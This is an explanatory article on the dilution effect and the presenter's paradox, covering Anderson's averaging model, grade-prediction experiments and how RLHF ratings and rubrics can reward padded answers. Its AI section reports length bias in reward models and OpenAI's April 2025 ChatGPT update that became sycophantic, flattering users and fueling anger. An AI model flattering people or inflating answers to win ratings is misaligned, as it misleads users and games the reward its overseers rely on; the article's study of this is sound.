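# The Dilution Effect and the Presenter's Paradox: When Adding Weak Material Lowers a Judgment

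## Adding, averaging and why extra material can hurt

The dilution effect and the presenter's paradox are two findings from the psychology of judgment. In both, adding weak material to strong material often leaves people with a milder opinion of the whole than the strong material alone would have given them. Psychologists have found this in impressions of other people, and consumer researchers have found it in product bundles. It also matters for AI assistants, because developers train them on ratings of their answers, and an answer can contain a lot that the user did not need.

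In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) compared people who put an offer together with people who judge it. In one study, the "offer" was a penalty for littering. Students imagined a highway sign that announced the penalty as either $750 or $750 and two hours of community service. Those who read the version with community service rated their penalty as less severe, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also asked government employees which penalty they would recommend to a governor who wanted less litter, and most chose the one with community service.

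A $750 fine plus two hours of community service is a heavier penalty than the fine alone, because the driver loses the same money and some time as well. The employees seem to have added the penalties in this way, but the students, judging by their ratings, did not.

### Two rules for combining items

Under the adding rule, every item above neutral raises the total, however weak it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $750 fine has a severity of 6 and two hours of community service a severity of 2, where 0 is neutral. The total is 6 + 2 = 8, so the fine and service together seem more severe than the fine alone.

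Under the averaging rule, the overall rating is a weighted mean, so an item worth less than the current rating lowers it. With equal weights, the same two items give (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, and the longer penalty looks lighter than the fine alone. If a judge gave the service less weight than the fine, the rating would be between 4 and 6, which is closer to the modest drop in the students' ratings.

Weaver and colleagues compare this to adding warm water to a hot tub. The tub then holds more heat, but its temperature is lower. Whether a judge should add or average depends on the question. Averaging makes sense for judging how good a restaurant's dishes generally are. To judge the total burden of a penalty, people should add its parts, which is why the students' ratings look odd.

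The presenter's paradox is that people who put together an offer add mildly good items, and the people who evaluate it then value it less. According to Weaver and colleagues, this happens because presenters consider each item separately and ask whether it is better than nothing, which a small extra usually is, while evaluators form a single impression of the whole offer. In a University of Michigan account of the research, Weaver gives the example of a cashmere sweater as a gift. Most givers who can afford it would add a $10 gift card for a coffee house, but the recipient is likely to find the sweater alone more generous.

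### Useless facts, and judging one thing or two

The dilution effect comes from a different task, in which people predict an outcome. Diagnostic information helps to predict that outcome, while nondiagnostic information, taken by itself, does not. If the outcome is a student's grades, the number of hours the student studies each week is diagnostic and the number of plants the student keeps is not. People who know only that a student studies three hours a week predict poor grades. People who also learn about the plants predict grades closer to average. The dilution effect is this shift toward less extreme predictions when nondiagnostic information is added to diagnostic information. These definitions follow Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*. The phrase "taken by itself" matters because a fact that is useless alone could become useful beside another.

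A useless item should leave a prediction unchanged. It does under the adding rule (6 + 0 = 6), and under the averaging rule if the judge gives the item no weight. But a neutral item with any weight pulls the average toward neutral, and with equal weights (6 + 0) / 2 = 3. The puzzle is why people give weight to facts they would call useless if they saw them alone. One suggestion is the conversational norm of relevance, the listener's assumption that a speaker mentions only what matters. People may therefore infer that a detail is relevant because the experimenter mentioned it. Another factor is accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to others. Tetlock and Boettger argue that it leads people to use more of the available information without making them better at telling which of it is useful.

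Judgments also depend on whether people can see an alternative. A person judges one option alone in separate evaluation, and two or more options side by side in joint evaluation. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the example of a house hunter who looks over a batch of houses, turns them all down, and then says yes or no to each new house as it comes up. The kind of house she would buy may differ between the two phases. They treat the two modes as ends of a continuum, because in the later phase she will still compare each house with the ones she remembers.

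In the littering study, each student saw one penalty and each employee saw both, so the two groups differed in role and in mode of evaluation. Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, separated these factors using product bundles and concluded that a substantial part of the original finding comes from the mode of evaluation.

### Irrelevant, weak and wrong

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant what temperature the middle of a roast chicken should reach. The correct answer is one number, but the assistant might add other material. A line on the history of chicken farming would be irrelevant. A suggestion to warm the plates would be weakly favorable, because a few readers will be glad of the tip and most will not care. A second temperature that is false could make somebody ill.

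An item below neutral should lower a judgment, and it does under either rule. If one item is worth 6 and another −3, adding gives 3 and averaging gives 1.5. Sound evidence that points the other way should also moderate a judgment. A student who studies 31 hours a week but finds most courses boring deserves a more cautious prediction than one known only to study 31 hours a week, and Tetlock and Boettger accept moderation in such cases as justified.

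A judge who adds would leave the answer's score unchanged for the chicken-farming line and raise it slightly for the plate-warming tip, while a judge who averages and gives them any weight would lower the score for both. In an AI answer, either one can be padding, meaning text that could be cut without loss to the person who asked. Whether text is padding depends on the asker, so the plate-warming tip is padding for a line cook but possibly not for someone nervous about a first dinner party.

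### How ratings train an AI assistant

An AI assistant starts out as a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe for turning it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. Next, people compare different answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers use these preferences to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as the raters would. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

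*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula linking raters' choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means that people should prefer it about 73 percent of the time.

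The formula doesn't record why a person chose A. If raters pick the longer answer somewhat more often than chance, for whatever reason, the reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward longer answers. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and lists length bias among the method's known problems.

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model chooses between two answers according to a written principle, and developers train the assistant on those choices. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. This is a concern for padding because noise tends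 to average out over many comparisons, but if an AI judge consistently favors padded answers, the assistant learns to produce them.

Developers can also break the judgment up with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an AI judge checks an answer against one by one. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. It also includes a softer "principle" that the answer should avoid "unnecessary or irrelevant details".

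Not every rubric has a criterion about padding, and the scoring method makes that omission matter. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines the reward as the fraction of criteria that an answer passes, all weighted equally. This is a mean, but in practice it behaves like an adding rule because the number of criteria stays the same however long the answer gets. An answer that passes seven of ten criteria scores 0.7. Adding a paragraph that satisfies an eighth raises the score to 0.8, while adding five paragraphs that satisfy no further criteria leaves it at 0.7, unless one of the criteria is about padding.

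Users also rate answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how these ratings contributed to a bad update of ChatGPT in April 2025. The company had added them as an extra reward signal, along with several other changes, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. It began to withdraw the update three days after launch. A small preference among raters for padded answers can become an assistant's habit in the same way.

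### The question about scores

On the whole, raters do not seem to punish weak additions in AI answers, although the littering sign example suggests they would. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that features such as response length were associated with people's ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities that a survey had asked them about. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a set of medical tests, AI judges generally gave longer answers better marks. But a longer answer may contain more useful material rather than padding, and an association between length and ratings cannot show which is the case.

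An answer with weak additions may score higher partly because of how it is rated. Raters who compare two answers are in joint evaluation, where the extra paragraph is what sets one answer apart. Krüger and colleagues suggest that buyers of product bundles attend most to whatever one option has and the other lacks. Raters who use a rubric score an answer piece by piece, much as a presenter does.

Whether an answer with extra material should score lower depends on what the score is for. If the score is supposed to reflect how useful the answer was to the person who asked, text that this person could not use should not raise it. Whether that text should lower the score depends on how much time and effort it adds for the reader. The right temperature for a chicken, for example, is harder to find in the sixth paragraph than in the first line. Deducting points for every word would account for this,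 but it would also penalize a long answer to a question that needs one.

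## Trait adjectives: the averaging model and its rivals

Much of the evidence for the averaging rule comes from a task in which people read a short list of adjectives, such as "loyal" and "blunt", imagine a person with those traits, and rate how much they would like that person. Asch (1946) described two views of how people form the impression. In the first, they react to each trait separately and add up their reactions. In the second, which Asch favored, they try to grasp the whole person and perceive each trait in relation to the others. The psychologist Norman Anderson later argued that people do treat the traits separately, but average them.

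### Anderson's 1965 experiment

Anderson tested averaging against adding in an experiment published in 1965. He used adjectives that were highly favorable, moderately favorable, moderately unfavorable or highly unfavorable. Ratings he later collected for 555 trait words, on a scale from 0 to 6, show how widely such words differ. Birnbaum's *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* (1974) used words from that list, including "trustworthy" (5.39), "lighthearted" (4.24), "listless" (1.69) and "mean" (0.37).

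Each of Anderson's lists had two or four adjectives. Some lists came entirely from one range, while others combined two extreme adjectives with two moderate ones from the same side of neutral. Participants rated each imagined person on a scale where 50 was neutral.

Two highly favorable adjectives drew a mean likability rating of about 73, and adding two moderately favorable ones lowered it to about 71. Two highly unfavorable adjectives drew a mean rating of about 24, and adding two mildly unfavorable ones raised it to about 26.

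These shifts are only about two points, but the adding rule predicts shifts in the opposite direction. A person described only by four moderately favorable adjectives was rated about 63, well above neutral, so under that rule, adding two such adjectives to two excellent ones should have raised the rating.

The favorable lists also fit the averaging model in more detail. Four highly favorable adjectives were rated about 79, four moderately favorable ones about 63, and a list with two of each halfway between. The unfavorable lists fit less well. Four highly unfavorable adjectives were rated about 18 and four moderately unfavorable ones about 40. The mixed list was rated 26, below the halfway point of 29, as if the worst adjectives counted for more.

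### The formula

Anderson's averaging model is

R = (w0·s0 + Σ wi·si) / (w0 + Σ wi)

R is the rating of the whole person. Each adjective i has a scale value si, which is how favorable the judge finds it, and a weight wi, which is how much it counts. Σ means the sum over all the adjectives. The initial impression, s0, is the rating the judge would give before learning anything about the person, and w0 is its weight. Because the formula divides by the total weight, R is a weighted mean of s0 and the adjectives' scale values, so it cannot be above the highest of these values or below the lowest.

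To see what one more item does, let W be the total weight so far, including w0. R is the top of the fraction divided by W, so the top of the fraction equals W·R. If the judge then learns of a new item with weight w and value s, the new rating is

R′ = (W·R + w·s) / (W + w)

and the change is

R′ − R = (W·R + w·s − W·R − w·R) / (W + w) = w(s − R) / (W + w)

Because weights are positive, a new item lowers the rating when its value s is below the current rating R and raises it when s is above R. The item's weight w affects only how far the rating moves. The move is smaller when W, the weight already accumulated, is large, so the tenth item usually matters less than the second.

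Suppose that the initial impression is 50 and every weight is 1. Two adjectives worth 90 each give (50 + 90 + 90) / 3 = 76.7. From there:

| What the judge learns next | Calculation | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two more adjectives at 70 | (230 + 140) / 5 | 74 |
| Two more adjectives at 90 | (230 + 180) / 5 | 82 |
| One more adjective at 80 | (230 + 80) / 4 | 77.5 |
| One neutral adjective at 50 | (230 + 50) / 4 | 70 |

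Adding the traits valued at 70 lowers the rating, even though they are good traits, because 70 is less than 76.7. Anderson's experiment showed the same pattern. Adding the neutral adjective lowers the rating more, which is the model's version of the dilution effect.

The adjective at 80 is worse than both adjectives already on the list, but it raises the rating because it is above the current rating, which the initial impression is still holding down. The current rating rises as more adjectives at 90 are added. With three, it is exactly 80, and adding an adjective at 80 changes nothing. With four, it is 82, and adding the same adjective lowers it slightly, to 81.7. So under this model, a fairly good item can raise the rating of a short list but lower the rating of a longer list of the same quality.

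### Why more of the same makes a rating more extreme

The two extra adjectives at 90 raise the rating from 76.7 to 82 although they are no better than the first two. Psychologists call this the set-size effect, in which more items of equal quality make a rating more extreme. It occurs in the formula because each new adjective reduces the initial impression's share of the total weight. The rating is 70 with one adjective at 90 and 84.3 with six, and it approaches but never reaches 90 as more are added.

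The averaging model needs the initial impression to explain the set-size effect. Without it, two adjectives at 90 and four adjectives at 90 would both average 90. According to *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation* (Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum, 1992), the set-size effect led to the idea of an initial impression. That makes the initial impression a little suspect as an explanation of the same effect, so independent evidence for it is useful.

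Kaplan (1970), in *Forming impressions of personality*, went looking for some. He asked 600 male students to spend seven minutes listing words that could describe other people's behavior, and scored the first twelve words from each. From these he picked 18 students who had written mostly positive words and 18 who had written mostly negative ones, on the assumption that they would start with different initial impressions of a stranger. The two groups then rated people with one to six traits, all highly favorable or all highly unfavorable, on what became a 0–70 scale. Kaplan reports these means:

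| Number of traits | Favorable traits, positive students | Favorable traits, negative students | Unfavorable traits, positive students | Unfavorable traits, negative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6 | 54.0 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 11.6 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 62.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

The set-size effect appears in every column, and the positive students gave higher ratings throughout. Both results fit the model, but the model also predicts that the gap between the groups should shrink as traits are added, because the initial impression counts for less. If all weights were equal, the initial impression's share of the judgment would fall from a half with one trait to a seventh with six. The gap of 4.7 points for one favorable trait would then shrink to about 1.3 for six, but the actual gap for six was 4.3.

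Kaplan suggested that the traits were partly redundant. If a person is already described as "loyal" and "honest", then "trustworthy" may tell the judge little that is new, so six traits may carry much less information than six separate facts. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, at least within the model. If the extra traits had carried no weight, the initial impression would have kept its influence, but the ratings would also have stopped getting more extreme, and they did not. Perhaps people who list pleasant words also rate everybody a little higher for reasons unrelated to an initial impression.

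The set-size effect does not depend on rating scales. In *Person preference choices*, Levin, Schmidt and Norman asked people which of two persons they would rather have as a friend, and by how much. People tended to prefer the person described by more positive or fewer negative adjectives, and the strength of their preference varied with the difference in the number of adjectives.

### Adding as a rival

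The summation model, or adding rule, gives the rating as w0·s0 + Σ wi·si, without dividing by the total weight. It explains the set-size effect without relying on the initial impression, because each additional good trait raises the rating. So the set-size effect doesn't favor averaging over adding.

Birnbaum points out that adding and averaging with fixed weights are equivalent when every list has the same number of items. Dividing by the same number every time only changes the scale. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to change the number of items, as Anderson did, or change the total weight in some other way.

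In the second experiment of *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility* (Birnbaum, Wong and Wong, 1976), 50 students rated people described by one or two adjectives. Each adjective came from an acquaintance who had known the person for one meeting, three months or three years. Replacing "malicious" with "understanding" changed the rating less when there was a second adjective. The averaging rule predicts this, because each adjective has a smaller share of the weight when there are two. The adding rule predicts the same change in both cases.

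In the first experiment, the students estimated the true value of a used car from its "blue book" price, a standard guide to what such cars are worth, and the opinion of a friend who had inspected it. The friend was an ordinary driver, someone who had taken a few auto shop classes, or an expert mechanic. When the blue book price was $350 and the friend thought the car was worth $700, the students' average estimates were $449 for the ordinary driver, $525 for the friend who had taken classes, and $592 for the mechanic.

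Any model that gives more weight to expertise predicts that result. But the blue book price also mattered less when the friend knew more about cars. Averaging predicts this because the friend and the book share the total weight, whereas under the adding rule one source's influence should not depend on the other. The researchers estimated weights of 0.145 for the ordinary driver, 0.745 for the mechanic and 0.255 for the blue book, so when combined with the blue book, the driver's opinion had about 36 percent of the total weight and the mechanic's about 75 percent.

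People might average two prices only because a car cannot be worth both. But a person can be both "loyal" and "malicious", and Birnbaum and colleagues included the adjective experiment partly for this reason. The same formula worked for both tasks, which is good evidence that averaging is more than a way of settling disagreements.

### When the weights are not equal

In the simplest version of the model, every adjective in a given position has the same weight. Replacing one adjective with a better one should therefore raise the rating by the same amount whatever the other adjective is. If the ratings are graphed with a separate line for each of the other adjectives, the lines should be parallel. Anderson treated parallel lines as the main evidence that people combine traits by a simple rule.

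The parallel lines were also evidence against Asch's view that traits change one another's meaning. Anderson (2016), in *Information Integration Theory*, gives the example of "preoccupied", which seems to mean one thing in an earnest person and something else in an unproductive one. If people reinterpreted the word each time, the lines would generally not be parallel. Anderson reports that they stayed parallel even when people first wrote a paragraph about the person in their own words, which should have given them every opportunity to reinterpret the traits. He concludes that the strong feeling that traits interact is misleading.

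Birnbaum's experiments made this account look too simple. He paired each of five adjectives with each of five others and had 300 students rate the likability of a person described by each pair on a nine-point scale. A better adjective raised the rating much more when its partner was likable than when it was not. Close to nine in ten students showed this pattern individually, so it was not an artifact of averaging over different people. "Self-confident and malicious" was also less likable than "shy and malicious", although self-confidence was the more likable trait in other combinations. This smaller effect is closer to what Asch had in mind. Perhaps a confident malicious person seems more likely to act on the malice.

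The simple model might still describe people's impressions exactly if they use the rating scale unevenly, so that a step from 2 to 3 stands for a bigger difference in liking than a step from 7 to 8. Birnbaum found that a suitable rescaling of the ratings removed most of the fanning. To test whether the rescaling was legitimate, he had students judge how much more they would like one two-trait person than another. The order of these differences was inconsistent with any additive model, and he concluded that the interaction was real.

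In *Context Effects as Foundation for Unified Theory*, Anderson replies to evidence of this kind. He agrees that nonparallel lines were common in the early work and hard to interpret, but argues that averaging gives parallel lines only when the weights are equal. If a bad trait weighs more than a good one, the lines should fan out much as Birnbaum's did, and experiments that deliberately changed the weights produced the departures from parallel lines that the model predicted. Anderson sees a strength of averaging in this, because unequal weights make it possible to measure how important a trait is separately from how good it is.

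Unequal weights fit Birnbaum's data well. His best estimates of the weights, from the least to the most likable adjectives, were 1.92, 1.18, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.90. The least likable adjectives had a value of 1.49 and the most likable a value of 7.83. A person described by one of each should therefore get a rating of (1.92 × 1.49 + 0.90 × 7.83) / 2.82, or about 3.5, which is well below the scale's neutral point of 5. Equal weights would give 4.7.

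But this version used ten estimated numbers to fit fifteen data points, so a good fit is only weak evidence for it. Birnbaum preferred a range model, in which the rating depends on the average of the items and on the distance between the best and the worst. With one extra estimated number, this model accounted for about 80 percent of the variation that the constant-weight model left unexplained. In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), people rated pairs of bad acts, such as pocketing a tip meant for a waitress and poisoning a neighbor's dog, and the range accounted for more than half of what the simple models missed.

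Mellers and colleagues suggest that bad traits weigh more because each trait brings to mind a range of possible people, who vary less in likability when the trait is bad. Some intelligent people are likable and some are not, whereas nearly everyone who is cruel is unpleasant. If a judge picks the rating that is as likely to be too high given the bad trait as too low given the good one, and both spreads are symmetric, the rating is a weighted average in which each trait's weight is one divided by its standard deviation.

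In an invented example, "obnoxious" has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and "trustworthy" has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20. The weights are the reciprocals of the standard deviations, 0.1 and 0.05, so the combined rating is (2 + 4) / 0.15 = 40, which is two standard deviations from each mean. Mellers and colleagues asked people how many out of 100 persons with a given trait they would like or dislike to various degrees, and the answers varied less for unfavorable adjectives.

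As long as each item keeps its own weight, an item still lowers the rating exactly when its value is below R, and a bad item with more weight lowers it further. In the earlier example, one adjective at 20 takes the rating from 76.7 to 62.5 if its weight is 1, and to 54 if its weight is 2. The derivation fails if a new item changes the weights of the items already there, as the range model implies it can, and the threshold is then only a rough guide.

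### Mixed lists, and cases where people add

The threshold also depends on the set-size effect following the formula. In *Set-size effect in impression formation as a function of set homogeneity-heterogeneity*, Singh found that it does not always do so. Thirty people rated sixteen imagined people, each described by four or eight traits that were either homogeneous or heterogeneous.

The averaging model predicts the same set-size effect whether the traits in a list have equal or mixed values. In the equal-weight example, four traits that average 80 give 74 and eight give 76.7, whether every trait is worth 80 or half are worth 70 and half 90. Singh found the predicted effect only in the homogeneous lists.

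Variety does not always weaken the effect, however. Thompson compared lists of traits from the same dimension of personality with lists of equally positive or negative traits from different dimensions. Adding traits made ratings more extreme in both cases, but much more so when the traits came from different dimensions. This fits Kaplan's point about redundancy, since a second word for honesty adds less than a first word for humor. The averaging formula has no term for variety of subject or variety of quality, which may well have different effects.

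People sometimes judge by the total rather than the average. *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation* describes an experiment in which men and women compared two sets of incomes, one with the higher total and the other with the higher mean. An example would be three incomes of $4,000, which total $12,000 and average $4,000, against incomes of $5,000 and $6,000, which total $11,000 and average $5,500. When all the incomes in a set belonged to one person or to members of one family, people tended to give the higher economic status to the set with the higher total. When the same incomes belonged to members of a group, they tended to favor the set with the higher mean.

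Adding incomes makes sense for a family, which can pool its money, while averaging makes sense for a group in which another low earner makes no one richer. Participants in *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation* seem to have chosen a rule to suit what the numbers represented, and a model that always averages can't explain that choice. The rule can also depend on whether people see one option or two, and on what they are judging, as in experiments on sets of furniture or computer equipment.

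Some psychologists have proposed that people both average and add. Seta, Haire and Seta (2008), in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, asked 20 students to imagine either a serious misfortune, such as major car trouble, or a serious misfortune plus spilling food on their shirt in class. On a scale up to 100, the students felt less bad about the pair (a mean of 47) than about the serious event alone (59). Fifteen of the 20 also chose the pair when they had to pick. In later experiments, people felt worse about two events of similar severity than about one.

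In Seta and colleagues' model, people are sensitive to both the total and the average, and they attend more to the average when the events differ greatly. Averaging with an initial impression could also explain much of this. If someone starts at −1, one mild event at −4 gives −2.5, ten give −3.7 and a hundred give −3.97, but the average can never fall below −4. Seta and colleagues point out that if many small troubles felt as bad as one serious one, people would therefore have to be adding to some extent.

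### What the formula leaves open

The averaging formula predicts a rating from a list of values and weights. It doesn't explain how a trait gets its value, or why a judge should give any weight to a trait that is hardly relevant. Because the weights are free to vary, the formula can be fitted to many results after the fact.

The formula also fits more than one mental process. People could keep all the adjectives in mind and take a rough mean at the end, or they could start from an initial impression and move part of the way toward each new adjective, by the fraction w/(W + w). The derivation above shows that the two procedures give the same number, so the final ratings cannot tell them apart. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, a report on how people draw inferences from samples, describes averaging as one of the best-supported findings in research on judgment, but that support does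 not by itself show which process people use.

Order effects give some evidence about how people form an impression. Anderson describes a 1963 experiment in which people best remembered the last adjectives on a list, but the first ones most influenced their rating. So they probably did not form the impression at the end from the adjectives they could recall. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* reports the opposite order effect in its inference task, where the most recent evidence had a strong influence. The formula can fit either pattern if the weights depend on an item's position, but it does not predict which will occur.

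## Predicting a student's grades from useful and useless details

Averaging explains the dilution effect only if people give some weight to details they consider useless. Psychologists have often studied why people might do this by asking them to predict a student's grades, as Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley did in their 1981 paper on the dilution effect. Participants learned that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and predicted his grade point average (GPA), which American colleges usually report on a scale from 0 to 4. Irrelevant details, such as the student's plants, made the predictions less extreme in both cases, sometimes dramatically, according to Tetlock and Boettger.

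Tetlock and Boettger ran their own version with 160 undergraduates, ten in each condition. They described a student named Robert, and some participants learned only how long he studied. Others also learned, for example, that his friends considered him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he called himself cheerful, and that he had never dated one person for more than two months. Participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts and then predicted his GPA. The experimenters had told them to predict 3.0, roughly the average at Berkeley, if they felt they had no useful information. That instruction may have encouraged moderate predictions, because someone who has read four useless facts may feel poorly informed despite also knowing how long Robert studied.

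### How researchers decide that a detail is useless

To choose the details, Tetlock and Boettger adapted a pretest from the 1981 paper. Forty-five students rated 50 facts about a person. They gave a fact a plus if, by itself, it suggested a very high GPA, a minus if it suggested a very low one, and a zero if it was of no value either way. A fact counted as nondiagnostic only if at least 80 percent of the students gave it a zero.

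Facts that are useless individually might still help predict grades when combined. Tetlock and Boettger, following a 1982 study by Zukier, therefore asked 15 other students about a person who had all of the useless traits. These students saw no reason to expect especially good or bad grades.

Another possibility is that a trait like cheerfulness suggests an ordinary student, and ordinary students get average grades. Predicting a GPA closer to average would then be reasonable. To check this, another 40 people could also say that a fact pointed to an average GPA. More than 80 percent still judged each of the useless facts to be uninformative.

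Neither check covers the useless facts combined with the study hours. Playing tennis might suggest one thing about a student who studies 31 hours a week and another about a student who studies three.

### A large replication found no dilution

The best evidence on the grade-prediction task is now negative. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, gave 796 people information that suggested either a low or a high GPA. Some of them also read nondiagnostic details, such as that the student described himself as cheerful. The researchers preregistered their plan and used a range of details so that the result would not depend on a few odd ones. They found no evidence of dilution and concluded that the effect is less robust than psychologists had claimed. Tetlock and Boettger's experiment had ten people per condition,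 so chance had much more influence on its averages.

Dilution has turned up in other tasks, although the evidence is not always strong. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, had 185 people read about a death in Paris and estimate the probability that the defendant, Siem, had assaulted the victim. They used a court case partly to make people less likely to treat a detail as relevant just because an experimenter had mentioned it. The diagnostic information was that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute about drugs, and the useless information was that he took long strides and liked brightly colored clothes.

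When the information came from no particular source, the threats alone raised the average estimate from 60.7 to 69.9 percent. Among people who also read about the strides and the clothes, it rose from 64.4 to 69.2. Madsen and colleagues compared the increases, 9.3 and 4.8 points, and counted the smaller one as dilution. But the final estimates were nearly identical, so the difference came from the groups' starting points. In another version, witnesses gave the information, and the final estimates were 66.3 percent without the useless testimony and 61.3 percent with it. But the useless testimony came from an unreliable witness, who may have weakened the case in other ways.

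An explanation of dilution therefore has to allow for cases in which useless details make no difference.

### Judging by similarity

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley explained dilution with the representativeness heuristic, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People who use this heuristic predict the outcome that best fits their impression of a person. To predict Robert's grades, they compare him with their pictures of a student who gets poor grades and one who gets good grades.

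In Tversky's 1977 theory, two things are more similar when they share more features and less similar when either has features that the other lacks. A simple version is

similarity = a × (shared features) − b × (features only the person has) − c × (features only the picture has)

Suppose that people picture a poor student as someone who studies little, misses classes and hands in work late. Let a, the weight on shared features, be 1, and let b and c, the weights on features that only Robert or only the picture has, both be 0.1. If people know only that Robert studies three hours a week, he shares one feature with the picture and lacks two, so the similarity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If they also learn that he is honest, plays tennis, is cheerful and has short relationships, he has four features that the picture lacks. The similarity falls to 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4, although he still studies just as little.

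According to this account, the detail about tennis can change people's predictions even if they don't believe tennis affects grades. It only has to make Robert look less like their idea of a poor student. That would explain how people can call a detail useless in a pretest and still be influenced by it.

But the four details also lower Robert's similarity to a good student by 0.4, so he still resembles a poor student more than a good one by the same amount. If people predicted grades from that difference alone, their prediction would not change. The account works only if people also predict grades closer to the average when a student does not closely match any type they have in mind. Tetlock and Boettger describe this as a weaker perceived link between the lazy student and poor grades.

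### Details that fit the picture

A useless detail could also make a person fit a category better. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argued that a detail's effect on a prediction depends on whether it is typical of the category to which the diagnostic information assigns the person. They concluded from two experiments that nondiagnostic details can weaken a prediction, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. In their view, the 1981 experiments showed dilution because the details happened to make the student less typical of his category.

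If Robert, who studies three hours a week, also wears sweatpants to class, people could become more confident that his grades are poor. Plenty of good students wear sweatpants, so that alone is weak evidence about a person's grades, but it fits the popular image of a student who doesn't try very hard. Keeping a shelf of well-tended plants fits that image badly because it suggests patience and some sense of responsibility.

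If Peters and Rothbart are right, a pretest that rates each detail by itself cannot show whether the detail will dilute a prediction. The same detail might also have different effects on predictions about different students. Cheerfulness and tennis seem to suit a student who studies three hours a week better than one who studies 31, so they may dilute the prediction of good grades more than the prediction of poor ones. Typicality could also contribute to null results if some details in a set fit the student and others don't, but there is no sign that this happened in Highhouse and colleagues' experiment.

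### Beads and Bayes' rule

No formula gives the GPA of a cheerful student who studies three hours a week, but probability problems have correct answers, so they can show how far off people's judgments are.

*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1975 experiment by Shanteau that used two boxes of beads. Box A was 70 percent white and 30 percent red, and Box B was 30 percent white and 70 percent red. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, returning each bead before drawing the next, and participants did not know which box it was. In one condition the sequence was white, white, white, red, white, red. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the beads came from Box A.

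Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the correct answer. A white bead is 7/3 times as likely to come from Box A as from Box B, while a red bead is 3/7 times as likely. If the boxes were equally likely at the start, the odds in favor of Box A after two white beads are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84.5 percent. The next pair, one white bead and one red, leaves the odds unchanged because 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, and so does the last pair.

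| Beads so far | Bayes' rule | Average judgment | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW | 84.5% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| WWWR | 84.5% | 64.0% | 63.9% |
| WWWRWR | 84.5% | 60.6% | 60.9% |

The last column uses the averaging formula with an initial impression of 50. The pair of white beads has a value of 100, and each mixed pair has a value of 50. Each pair has a weight of 1, and the initial impression has a weight of 1.6, chosen to match the first judgment. The calculations are 180 / 2.6, 230 / 3.6 and 280 / 4.6. The model reproduces the decline well, but this is modest support because there are only three judgments to fit and some freedom in choosing the values.

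### Is dilution an error?

In the bead experiment, people were clearly wrong to change their estimates when they saw a mixed pair of beads, because such a pair is equally likely to come from either box. Their estimates were also too low before any dilution took place. After two white beads, the average was 15 points too low, at about the level that a single white bead would justify. After six beads, it was 24 points too low.

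Dilution can also bring people closer to the right answer. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, participants looked at simple visual displays and judged likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. (For one white bead the ratio is 7/3.) Researchers could check each judgment against the correct ratio. Participants showed the dilution effect, but they judged the mixture of diagnostic and nondiagnostic evidence accurately and overestimated the diagnostic evidence when it appeared alone.

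The proposed explanation is that people make inferences about features they have not seen. People who know only about the student's three hours of study would assume he has other bad habits too. Learning that he is honest and plays tennis would leave them less to assume. The prediction that needs explaining would then be the one based on study hours alone.

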